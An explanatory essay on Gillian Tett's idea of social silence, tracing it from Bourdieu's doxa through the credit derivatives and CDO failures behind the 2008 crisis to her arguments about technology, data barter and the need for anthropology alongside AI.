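# Gillian Tett's idea of social silence, from credit derivatives to AI

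## What social silence means, in Bourdieu and in Tett

Social silence is Gillian Tett's name for whatever a group doesn't discuss because it seems boring, too technical, taboo or too obvious. Tett, a British journalist with a doctorate in anthropology, thinks large risks tend to build up in these areas because people rarely check what they never discuss. She first used the idea to explain why so few people saw the financial crisis of 2008 coming, and later applied it to technology and artificial intelligence. She credits the idea to the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, and she did draw on his work, but her version differs from his more than she usually mentions.

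Before she covered finance, Tett studied marriage rituals in Soviet Tajikistan for her doctorate at Cambridge, living with a family in a mountain village three hours by bus from the capital, Dushanbe, as she recalls in *Introducing the Other “AI”* (2021). Her thesis argued that Islam was flexible enough to coexist with an officially atheist state. According to Caliskan's summary in *Great tragedy of anthropology* (2022), Muslim households dealt with economic problems in ways that made the Soviet order look and work better. Tett joined the Financial Times in 1993, reported from the former Soviet Union and Japan, wrote for the paper's Lex commentary column, and moved to the capital markets team in 2005. She has been Provost, or head, of King's College, Cambridge, since October 2023 and still writes a column.

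### What Bourdieu meant by doxa

Bourdieu developed the scheme from fieldwork among the Kabyle, a peasant people of Algeria, during the Algerian war. *Outline of a Theory of Practice* (Bourdieu, 1977) starts from the claim that every established order tends to make its own arbitrary arrangements look natural. When the fit between how a society works and how its members think is nearly perfect, the social world seems as self-evident as the physical one. Bourdieu calls this experience doxa, and writes that what is essential "goes without saying because it comes without saying". Doxa is different from believing that the arrangements are good, because holding that belief requires knowing that somebody could believe otherwise, and under doxa the question never comes up.

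Kabyle peasants, for example, treated the land as something close to a person, who returned a crop in exchange for care, and they held that only the master of the land should lead the plough. Nobody needed to explain this until some families began leaving the ploughing to their young men. The principle was then no longer obvious, so the older peasants had to put it into words: "The earth no longer gives because we give it nothing."

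At that point doxa gives way to argument. Bourdieu calls opinions that attack the old assumption heterodox and opinions that defend it orthodox. The defenders want to return to the time when the assumption needed no defence, but they never fully succeed. In Bourdieu's figure, orthodoxy and heterodoxy face each other inside an area labelled the universe of discourse, and around it lies doxa, the "universe of the undiscussed". The figure implies that two camps can be so absorbed in their disagreement that neither notices how much they both assume.

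Social silence helps the powerful mostly because they don't have to defend an arrangement that nobody questions. Kabyle divisions of labour, space and time by sex and age served mature men, and women and the young could soften the effects only by working within those divisions. People therefore have reason to fight over what is open to argument and what is taken for granted. Those at the bottom gain when more is opened to argument, while those at the top gain by keeping the boundary where it is or, if that fails, by falling back on orthodoxy as second best.

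Bourdieu's phrase "complicitous silence", which Tett has quoted more than once, comes about twenty pages later, in a passage on schools. Everyone can see that good qualifications lead to good jobs, but it is harder to see that the qualifications depend on what Bourdieu calls inherited cultural capital, roughly the knowledge and habits that children pick up from educated families. An education system that treats all candidates as formally equal makes a family advantage look like personal merit, so no one has to preach that the privileged deserve their place. Bourdieu concludes that the most successful ideological effects "have no need of words, and ask no more than complicitous silence".

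The complicity may be deliberate or involuntary. Bourdieu gives the example of an employer and a charwoman. Whether the employer treats her generously makes little difference to the social distance between them. The employer maintains that distance for another generation by choosing a sound investment or the best school for a son, and can do both without thinking about her.

### Tett's version and its four kinds of silence

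Tett took up the phrase a year after the crash. In *Eliminate financial double-think*, Tett (2009) wrote that politicians, voters and journalists had ignored the markets in debt and derivatives because these looked either very boring or too complex for anyone but a few technicians, which left bankers with minimal outside scrutiny. She wanted regulators to think more about "power structures, vested interests and social silence". The next summer, in *Silos and silences*, Tett (2010) gave the theory behind this advice. She paraphrased Bourdieu as saying that an elite keeps power by shaping how a society talks about the world as well as by controlling its wealth, and that the topics that never come up matter most.

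So anyone who uses the idea has to notice what people are not saying and ask who benefits from the silence.

Tett's list of reasons for silence varies. In 2010 she described the neglected topics as boring, irrelevant, taboo or unthinkable. In *Listening to Social Silence*, Tett (2021) described them as embarrassing, familiar or too complex, and in an interview with Thought Economics about her book *Anthro-Vision* she said embarrassing, self-evident, taboo, geeky or dull. Nearly all of these reasons fall into four kinds, which work differently enough to discuss separately.

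Boredom can keep a subject out of discussion without anyone intending it, because nobody goes looking for a dull subject. The people who decide what is interesting often have no stake in whether a subject is covered. In Tett's account, newspaper editors want events and colourful individuals, so a subject that offers neither goes uncovered even if everyone connected with it would happily talk.

Silence about a technical subject can also start without anyone intending it, because people who do not know the mathematics or the jargon leave the subject to those who do. But specialists can profit from outsiders' confusion, so they have little reason to clear it up, and some may well prolong it deliberately. Tett reports that most banks had an interest in keeping their credit business opaque because opacity protected their margins.

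People can hardly hide what seems too obvious to mention, because they have not noticed that there is anything to hide. Tett's *Listening to social silence; or what anthropologists can teach us* gives the best example. Engineers at General Motors and the German carmaker Opel kept running into trouble as they tried to design a car together. Managers blamed language or technical disputes. Researchers who watched the teams at work found that the engineers disagreed about what a meeting was. Some expected to receive decisions from above, others wanted to air their disagreements, and others thought the decision had already been made and the meeting would only rubber-stamp it. Whenever tempers rose, the teams called another meeting. No one asked what meetings were for, because each group thought it knew.

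Taboo is the exception, because people must know about a thing in order to avoid mentioning it. Tett gives no developed example, but Bourdieu has a good one. The Kabyle customarily gave a mason a meal when a house was finished. Around 1955, a mason who had learnt his trade in France went home without eating and asked for 200 francs in place of the meal, on top of the 1,000 francs for the day's work. This caused a scandal, because the meal was supposed to turn a paid job into an exchange of generosity, and the mason had put a price on it. Bourdieu calls the cash value of the meal the "best-kept and worst-kept secret", one that everyone must keep. Keeping it is a form of concealment, but nobody has to lead or plan it.

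Tett leans towards innocent explanations. In her piece about the carmakers, she writes that problems in companies rarely come from a "dastardly plot". That may be true, but one story about muddled engineers can't show how often plots are to blame. Her four kinds of silence show only that silence *can* arise without a plot. Finding out whether it did in a particular case requires investigating that case.

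In the Thought Economics interview, Tett defines social silence more loosely, as "fundamentally" a mismatch between people's stated intentions and their behaviour. Such a mismatch is different from silence, since a company can talk endlessly about a promise it never keeps. Savage Minds' *Anthropology and organisational change* (2016), a review of Tett's book *The Silo Effect*, lists attention to silences and attention to the gap between words and deeds as separate principles, and it seems better to keep them separate. The gap is still a useful clue, because people who spend their time on one thing and talk about another are probably leaving something undiscussed.

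### From a Tajik wedding to a bankers' conference

In May 1992, as gunfire rattled the windows of a hotel in Dushanbe, another British reporter asked Tett what the hell the point was of studying marriage rituals. She found one answer in Nice in 2005, at a conference of bankers who turned debts, mainly subprime mortgages, into securities for investors. Tett attended as a journalist, not at all sure what she would find. She had a sense of déjà vu as soon as she walked in, as Berrett (2010) reported in *A plea for engagement*, and the conference reminded her of Tajikistan.

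In *An Anthropologist on Wall Street*, published in Cultural Anthropology, Tett describes watching how the bankers' gathering in Nice bound people together, as she would have done at a Tajik marriage ceremony. The bankers had come from all over. They had formal rituals (PowerPoint presentations) and informal ones (chats on the sidelines). They also had a language that set them apart, and a founding story in which bankers had once hoarded risk and then learnt to spread it safely across the system.

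Tett then paid attention to what was missing. In the first couple of days, the speakers talked about numbers and almost never mentioned the human borrower at the far end of the chain. Everyone in the hall knew that somebody had to repay each mortgage and might fail to, but the way they talked about credit left no place for that person. Tett is fairly mild about who benefited. She thinks some bankers were probably greedy, but most wanted to get on with their jobs and had little incentive to challenge a system that they also believed was doing good. She describes them as acting in a state of "semi-consciousness".

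The story is a good demonstration, and the comparison with Tajikistan is important to it, because a reporter who had only attended banking conferences might have found the talk normal. But every conference leaves out thousands of subjects, and by the time Tett told the story to anthropologists, everyone knew that this one, the borrowers, had mattered.

### Where Tett departs from Bourdieu

Both writers think that silence can serve the powerful without anyone organising it, and this is the part of Bourdieu that Tett carries over best. The biggest difference is that doxa consists of assumptions, whereas a social silence in Tett's sense is usually a topic. Credit derivatives, the contracts that pass the risk of a borrower's default from one party to another, are the obvious example. Most people never discussed them, but bankers did so constantly, so the subject is hardly doxa by Bourdieu's definition.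 The bankers' own conviction that spreading risk had made finance safer comes much closer, because most of them took it for granted. In 2010 Tett uses the same vocabulary for both kinds of silence, writing that the wider public rarely discussed complex credit and that the theories behind it also rested on complicitous silence.

Power also plays a smaller part in Tett's concept than in Bourdieu's. In Bourdieu, someone powerful nearly always gains from what goes unsaid, but in Tett's General Motors example it is hard to find anyone who gained from the confusion over meetings. Her concept therefore applies to more cases, though the question of who benefits sometimes has no interesting answer.

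Bourdieu is rather pessimistic about ending a silence. He thinks people start to discuss what went undiscussed only when a crisis breaks the fit between the world and their ideas of it. Even then, those who suffer from the old arrangement need the means, and the words, to reject it. Tett thinks a trained outsider can notice a silence while times are still good. In the interview behind Booth's *The doxa of Gillian Tett* (2014), she recommends that every company have an anthropologist to spot what nobody is talking about. She adds that companies under pressure often cut such people first, which lends some support to Bourdieu's view.

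The phrase "social silence" seems to be Tett's. In 2010 she put it in quotation marks and attributed it to Bourdieu, but it does not appear in his pages on doxa or in those around the line about complicitous silence. He writes of the undiscussed, of complicitous silence and, in the story of the mason, of a "law of silence". Her phrase is a fair summary of these ideas. By the time of her piece on the carmakers, she was attributing the phrase to anthropologists in general.

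A remark in the Booth interview raises a more serious doubt about how well Tett follows Bourdieu. She says his doxa is "the field of accepted debate", with varieties of opinion inside it and the social silences outside. But in Bourdieu's figure, debate sits in the middle and doxa surrounds it. Tett is describing what he calls the universe of discourse. She seems only to have mixed up the labels, since *The Silo Effect*, published the following year, explains social silence with Bourdieu's own formula about what goes without saying, according to Savage Minds.

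The slip does not undermine Tett's main argument that important things lie beyond the limits of debate, since that holds whichever side is called doxa. But it does affect where one looks for silences. Tett likes to describe them as blank spaces on a map, which suggests missing topics that a curious person could find. Bourdieu places doxa on the "hither side of all inquiry", among the things that people assume before they start to argue. Someone looking for blank spaces in 2004 could have found credit derivatives, as Tett did, but might easily miss a premise that every speaker in a noisy debate shares, because the topic is already being discussed.

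## How silence hid the risks of credit derivatives

Tett's main example of social silence is the credit derivatives market, which grew from almost nothing in the mid-1990s to $51 trillion in outstanding contracts by June 2007 while few outsiders paid attention. In her book *Fool's Gold* (2009), she told its history through the J.P. Morgan bankers who did most to build it. In her 2010 paper, she asked why so few people had seen the danger, and blamed silence among outsiders and silos among insiders. A silo is a department, profession or way of thinking so cut off from others that nobody inside sees the whole.

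### How to make a safe investment out of risky ones

The best-known credit derivative, the credit default swap, works much like insurance. A bank that has made a loan pays a regular fee to another party, which covers the loss if the borrower defaults. A collateralised debt obligation, or CDO, is a pool of debts that a bank sells to investors in slices, which take losses in a fixed order.

*The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009) gives an example with two bonds, each of which should pay $1 but has a 10 per cent chance of paying nothing. An issuer pools them and sells two slices that each promise $1. The junior slice takes the first dollar of losses, so it fails if either bond defaults, while the senior slice fails only if both do. If the defaults are independent, the senior slice has a 1 per cent chance of failing (10 per cent of 10 per cent) and the junior slice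 a 19 per cent chance. But if the bonds always default together, the senior slice has a 10 per cent chance of failing, the same as each bond.

Bankers could repeat the process by pooling two junior slices from separate deals and slicing again. The new senior slice fails only 3.6 per cent of the time, provided the defaults are still independent. The result therefore depends heavily on correlation, the extent to which defaults happen together, and a small error in estimating it grows with each round of slicing. By mid-2007 the United States alone had 37,000 issues of sliced-up debt with the top credit rating.

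J.P. Morgan's Bistro deal of December 1997 helped turn credit derivatives into big business. As the sociologist Donald MacKenzie explains in his review of *Fool's Gold* for the London Review of Books, the bank wanted to shed the risk on $9.7 billion of loans to 307 companies. It sold investors the risk of only the first $700 million in losses, because it thought larger losses were all but impossible. The team called the remaining risk "super-senior" because it ranked above a slice that already had the top rating, AAA. Regulators wanted the bank to do something about this remaining risk too. Both sides considered it more or less imaginary, and the insurer AIG agreed to cover it for 0.02 per cent a year, or $1.8 million.

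This was reasonable enough for loans to large companies in different industries. The risk of mortgages was harder to estimate, because a rise in unemployment could hurt many homeowners at once, and there was almost no record of defaults on mortgage securities to show how large the effect might be. Some of J.P. Morgan's own team worried about this, and the bank did few mortgage deals. Other banks did many, and often kept the super-senior slices because they paid too little to attract most investors.

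### The financial iceberg

In 2004 the Financial Times asked Tett for a memo on what its Lex column should cover. She imagined how a Martian, or an anthropologist, who crashed into the banking world would map where the most activity was. She then compared that map with what journalists and politicians talked about. Shares got extensive coverage and currencies got some. Debt and derivatives got almost none, though they were growing fast and earning the banks large profits. She and her colleagues began to describe the financial system as an iceberg, with the stock market as the visible part.

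After Tett joined the capital markets team, she found out why reporters focused on shares rather than credit. When they wrote about shares, they could describe what a company had done, report how the price had moved and quote an executive. Credit offered very little of this. Banks restricted access to their staff, who rarely spoke on the record, and the important changes happened gradually. Trades took place privately, so a reporter who wanted the price of a credit default swap had to phone brokers and collect their guesses. Newspapers couldn't match the salaries of people who understood the mathematics, and editors who found the subject dull had little reason to try. Tett said in a talk to anthropologists that labelling something boring is "the easiest way to hide it in plain sight", according to CounterPunch's *How Will Gillian Tett Connect With the Natives of the US Left?*.

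Her best evidence is a search of Factiva, a database of the world's press. Of 116 million articles from January 2000 to July 2007, fewer than 200 mentioned the "SIV", or structured investment vehicle, a type of fund that borrowed short-term to hold securities like these. All of them were in specialist publications. CDOs had 1,710 mentions, again nearly all in the specialist press, apart from the Financial Times itself. But a search for jargon misses articles that described these products in ordinary words, and Tett gives no figure for a comparable subject that the press did cover.

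Because so few outsiders were looking, hardly anyone challenged the bankers' belief in spreading risk. Most officials shared it, and the International Monetary Fund said in 2006 that the practice had made the financial system more resilient. The bankers also believed that the more people traded risk, the more accurately the market would price it. Yet by 2005 many CDOs were so complex that hardly anyone traded them. They "just stayed there" on somebody's balance sheet, as Tett puts it in Cultural Anthropology, and banks had to value them with models because no market price existed. In her August 2009 column, Tett adds that some bankers who promoted the free flow of information were keeping detailed prices from spreading, and that believers in creative destruction assumed their own industry would escape the worst of it. CDOs had been a tool for shedding risk, but by 2006 banks were creating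 more and more of them mainly to let investors take on more risk by betting on the American housing market.

Tett's claim that few bankers spotted the contradiction about prices is probably too strong. MacKenzie's *End-of-the-World Trade* (London Review of Books, 2008) describes how, after the Enron scandal, auditors and accounting regulators began to insist on observable market values before traders could book a profit. In 2003 and 2004 the leading dealers responded by setting up standard credit indices with public prices. The main indices each covered 125 large companies, so their prices were no direct guide to the value of a CDO made of mortgages. Some insiders had therefore noticed and discussed the missing prices, but they fixed only the part of the problem that kept them from booking profits.

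### UBS and the silos

Tett found that departments within investment banks behaved more like warring tribes. They passed information up to their bosses but seldom to each other, and the desk that earned the most could ignore the risk managers who were supposed to restrain it. Her main example is the Swiss bank UBS. Peter Kurer, a member of its board, told the Financial Times that most of the board "had not even heard the word 'super-senior' before the summer of 2007". The bank's risk staff had told them that these instruments were AAA, like US Treasury bonds, and people didn't ask many questions.

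By then UBS owned about $50 billion of super-senior CDOs. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission's *Subprime Crisis* (2008), the regulator's public summary of its investigation, shows how a bank can overlook a holding of that size. The CDO desk could borrow cheaply from the rest of UBS, so even a small return looked attractive if it bought enough. Because the bank's main measure of risk relied on the AAA rating, the slices seemed to add almost no risk, and key internal reports left them out. Senior managers also saw only net figures, which excluded any position a desk had hedged, even if the hedge covered just the first 2 to 4 per cent of losses. UBS eventually wrote off about $21.7 billion on these slices, roughly half of its $42.8 billion in write-downs.

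Several people at UBS had information that might have helped. Internal auditors had told a risk committee that a top-rated CDO slice, unlike an ordinary AAA bond, could suddenly lose its protection in a falling market. The committee asked for a closer look at the investment bank's positions, but received the results only after the crisis had broken. Analysts in the bank's research group were publishing plenty of bad news about subprime mortgages, and even gave investors a telephone presentation called "How Bad is 2006 Subprime Collateral?", but the managers building up the position didn't act on this research.

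This is good evidence for silos but weaker evidence for silence, because the analysts shared their views openly, and senior managers repeatedly discussed and rejected hard limits on the growth of the balance sheet. The analysts did not expect AAA securities to suffer either, so talking to the CDO desk would have solved only part of the problem. The commission found no evidence that risk managers had recognised the danger and ignored it. It did find that traders regarded risk checks as tedious and obstructive, and that staff tended to get through them as quickly as possible, so boredom seems to have caused some harm inside the bank too.

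The commission's account is slightly awkward to rely on, because supervisors had missed the danger too. It says that nobody could have foreseen the practical effects of the crisis, but also that some competitors had begun cutting their exposure in the third quarter of 2006.

Nobody was well placed to add up the risks across banks. Each bank could see only its own trades, so it couldn't tell how many others were buying protection from AIG, which ended up insuring $560 billion of super-senior slices. Regulators were divided too. Britain had merged its financial supervisors into the Financial Services Authority but kept it separate from the Bank of England. The Bank's economists discussed interest rates and the money supply but rarely mentioned the boom in CDOs, while the Authority's supervisors examined banks one at a time and didn't usually draw conclusions about the whole system. Tett names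 Paul Tucker, then the Bank's head of markets, as a rare exception because he discussed a possible link between CDOs and the money supply in a 2006 speech.

*The Credit Crisis as a Problem in the Sociology of Knowledge* (MacKenzie, 2011), which draws on 87 interviews, provides the best independent support for the silo argument. Mortgage-backed securities and CDOs had very similar structures, but separate groups evaluated them differently. Specialists in mortgage securities worried mainly about borrowers repaying early, while specialists in CDOs worried about default and correlation. When banks began to build CDOs out of mortgage securities, the rating agencies' CDO groups accepted the ratings their mortgage colleagues had already given and analysed the result much like any other CDO. The new product was nobody's main concern. In October 2008 the International Monetary Fund estimated losses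 on it and closely related products at $290 billion, the largest single category in an estimated total of $1.4 trillion.

In *Safer than Safe*, a draft of his review, MacKenzie also points out that Tett's ethnography covers only the CDO bankers and not the mortgage specialists, which limits what she could have seen. The gap between the two groups did damage because it was profitable. Buying mortgage securities and repackaging them as CDOs made money because of how the agencies rated each stage. The CDO makers outbid the careful investors who had previously checked the riskiest slices, and lending standards slipped further.

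### Was it really silence?

Tett argues that complexity and opacity helped borrowing get so far out of control for so long. This is plausible, but it is hard to say how much they helped, and some people did speak up. She doesn't claim that silence alone caused the crisis. She also blames cheap money, poor regulation and an ordinary credit cycle, and says that insiders on large bonuses had little incentive to object.

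Claudio Borio and William White, economists at the Bank for International Settlements, questioned the bankers' creed in public. The organisation serves the world's central banks, so at least some officials could be expected to hear them. A few independent consultants, including Janet Tavakoli and Satyajit Das, also questioned the creed publicly. By 2006 some bankers were uneasy enough to send Tett's team anonymous emails. These people found the subject neither boring nor unthinkable, but the public critics lacked an audience that would act, and the bankers evidently thought it unsafe to sign their names.

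The anthropologist Annelise Riles had done fieldwork in the derivatives markets, and around 2002 she and her husband, who also studied finance, used to joke that they wouldn't put a penny of their own money into them. In a 2011 blog post that CounterPunch quotes at length, she asks why academics like her had not done more to make the problems known. They had felt unable to counter the enthusiasm for financial models in economics departments, business schools and regulators' offices, and it later turned out that many others had doubts and also thought they were alone. Riles saw the problem but kept quiet because everyone else seemed sure, so her account doesn't fit Tett's usual description of a neglected topic, but it may be the best evidence for Tett's general view.

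*The Tragedy of Getting What You Want*, the statistician Cosma Shalizi's admiring review of *Fool's Gold*, retells the book's story much less kindly and attributes the silence to more deliberate causes. In his account, the banks lobbied successfully to keep the new instruments unregulated and off organised exchanges, where customers could have compared prices. If he is right, the banks had worked for at least some of the opacity that put journalists off. Tett knows that banks protected their margins this way, but she gives more weight to editors' lack of interest. The two explanations are compatible, because editors' lack of interest would also have helped banks that wanted to be left alone.

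Shalizi's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that even a bank that knew about the danger might have ended up taking the risk. Banks compete for investors by offering high returns, and borrowing more raises returns for as long as the bets pay off. A prudent bank can't easily prove that it isn't just timid. J.P. Morgan understood the correlation problem and held back, but its results suffered by comparison, and Shalizi thinks its shareholders would probably have forced it to join in if the boom had lasted a little longer. He concludes that the new instruments "really weren't the problem", and that banks had simply borrowed far too much, thirty times their own capital or more. Work in Progress' *Superstitious learning and the credit crisis* (2016) suggests an even more ordinary mechanism, in which banks saw other CDO underwriters' share prices doing well and took this as a sign that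 the practice worked.

The risks may not have been hidden at all. Foote, Gerardi and Willen (2012), in *Why Did So Many People Make So Many Ex Post Bad Decisions?*, argue that mortgage-backed securities were "highly transparent" compared with most investments. Issuers supplied a lot of data, and buyers used it to work out fairly accurately what they stood to lose. They bought anyway because they expected house prices to keep rising. Some of the biggest winners, such as the hedge fund managers John Paulson and Michael Burry, had little or no experience of mortgages before they bet against the housing market. Their success supports Tett's faith in outsiders, but it also suggests that the facts were available to anyone who doubted the boom.

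Foote and his colleagues concede that top-rated CDO slices did much worse than top-rated slices of ordinary mortgage securities, even though the same banks had built both. Tett's explanation works best for that difference, because CDOs were more obscure and no single department covered them. It works less well for the housing boom, which people discussed all the time. The belief that prices would keep rising is closer to Bourdieu's doxa, an assumption people take for granted, than to the neglected areas Tett describes.

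In his London Review of Books piece, MacKenzie, who had met many of the bankers in *Fool's Gold*, largely shares Tett's judgment of them and rejects the suspicion that she had "gone native". The evidence mostly supports her explanation of why so few people understood the CDO machine. Silence seems to have given the risk-takers more time and fewer critics, but they took the risks mostly because of pay, competition and house prices.

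### What Tett wanted done

Tett's first remedy in 2010 was to publish more data about the market, and some had already appeared. Reviews by the European Central Bank and the Banque de France in 2009 showed that a small group of dealers did much of the trading in credit derivatives and were insuring one another. Risk that had supposedly left the banking system was circulating inside it. Tett thinks regulators and reporters might have spotted the build-up at AIG if they had seen such figures five years earlier, and she may well be right. But UBS's systems already produced a lot of information, and its managers still missed the one number they needed, so somebody also has to know what to look for.

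She also wanted managers and regulators to look across departments. Banks were under pressure to examine their risks as a whole, and central banks were starting to consider the financial system together with the wider economy. Such a view directly addresses what went wrong at UBS. It would do less to challenge a belief that every department shares, or to help a risk manager who sees the bank's overall risk but lacks the power to stop a profitable desk.

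Finally, Tett wanted journalists, politicians and other outsiders to keep watching finance after the crisis had passed. She was least confident about this, because newspapers had less money than before and it was as hard as ever to persuade editors to cover difficult subjects. She also doubted that banks would keep paying for stronger risk departments once regulators turned their attention elsewhere.

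## How Tett applied the idea to technology and AI

Tett expected people to keep ignoring dull subjects after the financial crisis. In her 2010 paper *Silos and silences*, she listed parts of finance that outsiders still mostly ignored even after they had learnt about credit derivatives: pensions, the repo market (where banks and funds borrow short-term against securities) and algorithmic trading, in which computer programs decide when to buy and sell shares.

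At the end of the paper she extended the argument to science, medicine, energy and manufacturing. She argued that as innovation speeds up, specialists do complex work that almost nobody outside their field understands or even knows about, although the results can affect everyone. She gave no examples from these fields and didn't mention AI, so her general claim rested on finance alone.

### Displaced workers and technology bubbles

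By 2014 Tett was worried about software. According to Booth, she wrote a Financial Times article about a book by Simon Head, a fellow at an Oxford institute for American studies. Head described how computer systems for running businesses were pushing people out of decent jobs and into unemployment or drudgery, while a small group of managers and owners got richer. Tett seemed most worried that hardly anyone could see this happening.

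Tett told Booth that if the researcher Brian Arthur was right, economies no longer had much trouble becoming more productive, and the hard part was sharing out the gains. She thought economists, politicians and journalists were overlooking that problem and were obsessed with GDP growth instead, even though GDP can rise while most people gain nothing. People had neglected credit derivatives, but they were already talking about the economy. Because they were using a measure that couldn't show who benefited, this example is closer to Bourdieu's idea of a shared assumption than most of Tett's other examples are.

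People had also begun to break the silence. Tett said that business leaders at Davos, the World Economic Forum's annual meeting, had just named inequality as the biggest risk to the world economy, and that people increasingly linked inequality to technology.

Booth objected that Tett made the change sound inevitable, when managers and owners choose these systems for profit. Tett replied that the real issue was displaced workers across the economy, rather than the effect of technology on particular companies. Both questions matter, but Tett's own method involves asking who benefits from what people leave out, and it should have led her to Booth's question. Managers and owners benefit when everyone talks about how technology affects jobs, because they don't have to defend their decision to install it.

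In 2018 Tett discussed the similarities between Wall Street and Silicon Valley on Hidden Forces, a podcast hosted by Demetri Kofinas. In Kofinas's summary, the comparison is mostly about bubbles. After 2008 investors put a lot of money into technology, and the valuations of private companies such as Uber and Theranos soared. The barely discussed topic that Kofinas mentions is the growth of corporate debt, so the episode is weak evidence that Tett already saw a social silence in technology itself.

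### Paying with data

Tett makes a more specific claim in *Anthro-Vision*, her 2021 book about what anthropology can contribute to business. She explained it in SALT's *Gillian Tett*, an interview for a series run by a conference organiser, with the example of Cambridge Analytica, one of several companies that gathered huge amounts of information about what people did online from about 2012. The companies used this information to predict people's behaviour and to influence it with targeted messages. Tett thinks this was in some ways no different from advertising, but Cambridge Analytica did it in politics, and its work caused a furore over the 2016 American election.

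Her argument is more about how such data changes hands than about the election. Someone who uses Gmail or Google Maps receives a useful service and gives up information in return. Neither side pays the other, so the trade doesn't fit easily into economists' models or the models investors use to value companies. People call the service free, but that word describes only the lack of payment. Tett prefers to call the exchange barter, a concept anthropologists use all the time.

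In this account, people don't discuss the exchange itself. It seems too obvious to mention, because users know that they pay nothing and rarely think any further. Once somebody calls it barter, it is natural to ask whether the terms are fair. Tett thinks the technology industry cannot come to feel more ethical to consumers unless people talk about the barter openly. She told Caliskan in 2022 that such exchanges are also very hard to capture without understanding culture, because culture shapes what people think things are worth.

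Tett goes too far when she says that economists can't count anything without a price. They can ask people how much money they would want for giving up a search engine for a month. Barter is also an imperfect word for trading data for services. Two people who swap a goat for a sack of flour can both see what they are giving up, but few users of a map service know what data they have handed over or what the company will do with it. The word draws attention to the trade but may make it sound fairer than it is.

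Tett's book *Anthro-Vision* also deals with the people behind AI products. Rob Johnson, who interviewed Tett for a 2021 Institute for New Economic Thinking podcast also titled *Anthro-Vision*, brought up the book's discussion of a chart shown at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. The chart maps the network behind Amazon's Alexa speaker, the Echo, including "ghost workers", people whose labour an AI system depends on but whom its users never see. These workers are missing from the usual picture of AI much as the borrowers were missing from the bankers' presentations in Nice.

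Later in the podcast, Tett herself said that "model-based moral disengagement" also occurs in the technology sector. She borrowed the phrase from the anthropologist Daniel Beunza, who uses it for financiers and economists so caught up in a model that they fail to see what it does to people's lives.

### Flipping the lens

Tett has compared the leaders of big technology companies with the bankers of the 2000s. In *Tribal knowledge*, Belton (2022) reports Tett's view that both groups believed their innovations were highly profitable and could only benefit humankind, and that both used jargon that shut everyone else out of the conversation. She didn't accuse the technology executives of lying to themselves, but she thinks people are most dangerous when they "half-believe" what they are saying.

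Facebook, Amazon, Uber and Google's parent company, Alphabet, were already employing anthropologists to get inside customers' minds. Tett wants these researchers to "flip the lens" and study the chief executives as a tribe instead. Research on customers can show a company that a product doesn't suit its users, but it is much less likely to reveal what managers never bring up in their own meetings.

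This advice follows from how Tett describes anthropology. In the Institute for New Economic Thinking podcast, she recommended three steps: getting to know people who think differently, using that experience to look at one's own group as an outsider would, and then looking for social silences. A company that studies only its customers takes only the first step.

It may still learn something about itself by accident. Tett told SALT that anthropologists' research shocked young engineers at the chipmaker Intel by showing them that the rest of the world didn't think about products as they did. Someone designing a device for an 80-year-old grandmother in India can't start from the assumptions of a product designer in Silicon Valley.

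Tett says less about how a company would study its own leaders. The best model is probably the research at General Motors, where researchers watched the engineers in their meetings. But technology executives would have to commission the research on themselves, and they would presumably decide who could read it. Tett said on the podcast that some companies were hiring anthropologists to examine their own structures, though she didn't name any.

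Even Tett's favourite example of good practice is about people who use the internet rather than the people who run Google. The research, which may well be valuable, comes from Jigsaw, a Google unit that works on problems such as online misinformation. In *The human factor*, a 2021 essay for the Financial Times, Tett quoted Jigsaw's research manager, Beth Goldberg, who said that the team couldn't rely on what it assumed would work and needed empathy. Tett cited Goldberg's work again in a lecture in May 2024, according to Newnham College's *The Margaret Anstee Centre Annual Lecture 2024* (2024).

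In the same lecture, Tett said that Microsoft had become the world's second-largest employer of anthropologists. She took this as a sign that technology companies were starting to build in some understanding of people. The ranking alone doesn't show whether those anthropologists study Microsoft's customers or Microsoft itself.

### The case for a second AI

Tett calls the remedy "anthropology intelligence", a second AI to complement artificial intelligence. It means studying the people and culture around a technology as well as the technology itself. She still wants to use data and models, and compares them to a compass in a dark wood. The compass is well worth having, but a walker who stares at it constantly will trip over a tree root.

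In *What's the best way to tackle COVID and climate change?*, a World Economic Forum interview published in February 2022, she gave three reasons why AI needs this help. She said AI collects vast amounts of data about human activity, looks for correlations and projects them into the future. But nobody records what people don't say, so the data tends to leave out social silences. Correlations also can't explain why people do things. And circumstances change, so the recent past isn't always a good guide to what will happen next.

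The warnings about correlation and change are familiar from statistics. The point about silence is more distinctive but only partly right. Data about what people do can reveal what they don't say, since someone who never mentions money troubles may still have taken out three loans. Tett's best evidence that the press had ignored complex credit came from counting words in a database. The information was already there, but somebody had to suspect that something was missing before it was useful, which is a fairly good argument for involving anthropologists.

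Her description of AI is also dated. It fits systems that predict what a customer will buy better than it fits the chatbots that became popular at the end of that year. In the same interview, Tett said, more confidently than most people would now, that no AI had ever invented a good joke, because jokes depend on assumptions that only members of a group share.

Tett also argued that outsiders were ignoring AI. As with credit before 2007, only a tiny elite had the technical knowledge, and everyone else looked away because the work seemed "boring and geeky and dull". She thought this left big ethical questions unexamined. People also knew little about who was writing the programs, even though a lack of diversity among coders could build biases into the results. She cited Alex Karp, head of the data company Palantir, who had said that society was handing enormous power to a small computing elite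 who worked in silos and probably weren't equipped to deal with it.

So Tett was describing both a silence about AI and a silence in the data that AI uses. She used the phrase "social silences" for the data, but her explanation of why outsiders ignored AI matches her usual definition of the idea. She applies the phrase to AI most clearly in the interview. In Belton's article she uses it more generally, for the unstated assumptions that anthropologists learn to notice, though the article is largely about technology companies. There is no known Financial Times column in which she uses the phrase about AI, though one may exist. Other writers have applied it to AI and credited Tett, as in the Carnegie Council's *Who Decides Who Decides What Conversations Are Allowed About Artificial Intelligence?*.

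In *Why a world drowning in AI needs a second type of AI*, a 2022 plenary talk for the Royal Anthropological Institute, Tett argued that anthropology urgently needed to take on the challenges and dangers of AI. More policymakers and business leaders had begun to appreciate the social side of technology, and she asked whether anthropologists would seize the opportunity.

She had reasons to doubt it. She told the Institute for New Economic Thinking that anthropologists train themselves to be inconspicuous so that they can observe people, and that most are suspicious of money and power. These habits make them good observers but very bad at pushing their way into the circles that economists dominate, so anthropologists may be partly to blame if AI companies don't hear from them.

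The best evidence Tett offers for combining the disciplines comes from medicine. She told the World Economic Forum that health workers spent months failing to beat Ebola in West Africa in 2014 with medical science alone, and that the epidemic came under control after the World Health Organization and others made more use of behavioural science. But foreign aid also increased greatly during the epidemic, so it is hard to say how much behavioural science contributed.

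### Trust in AI

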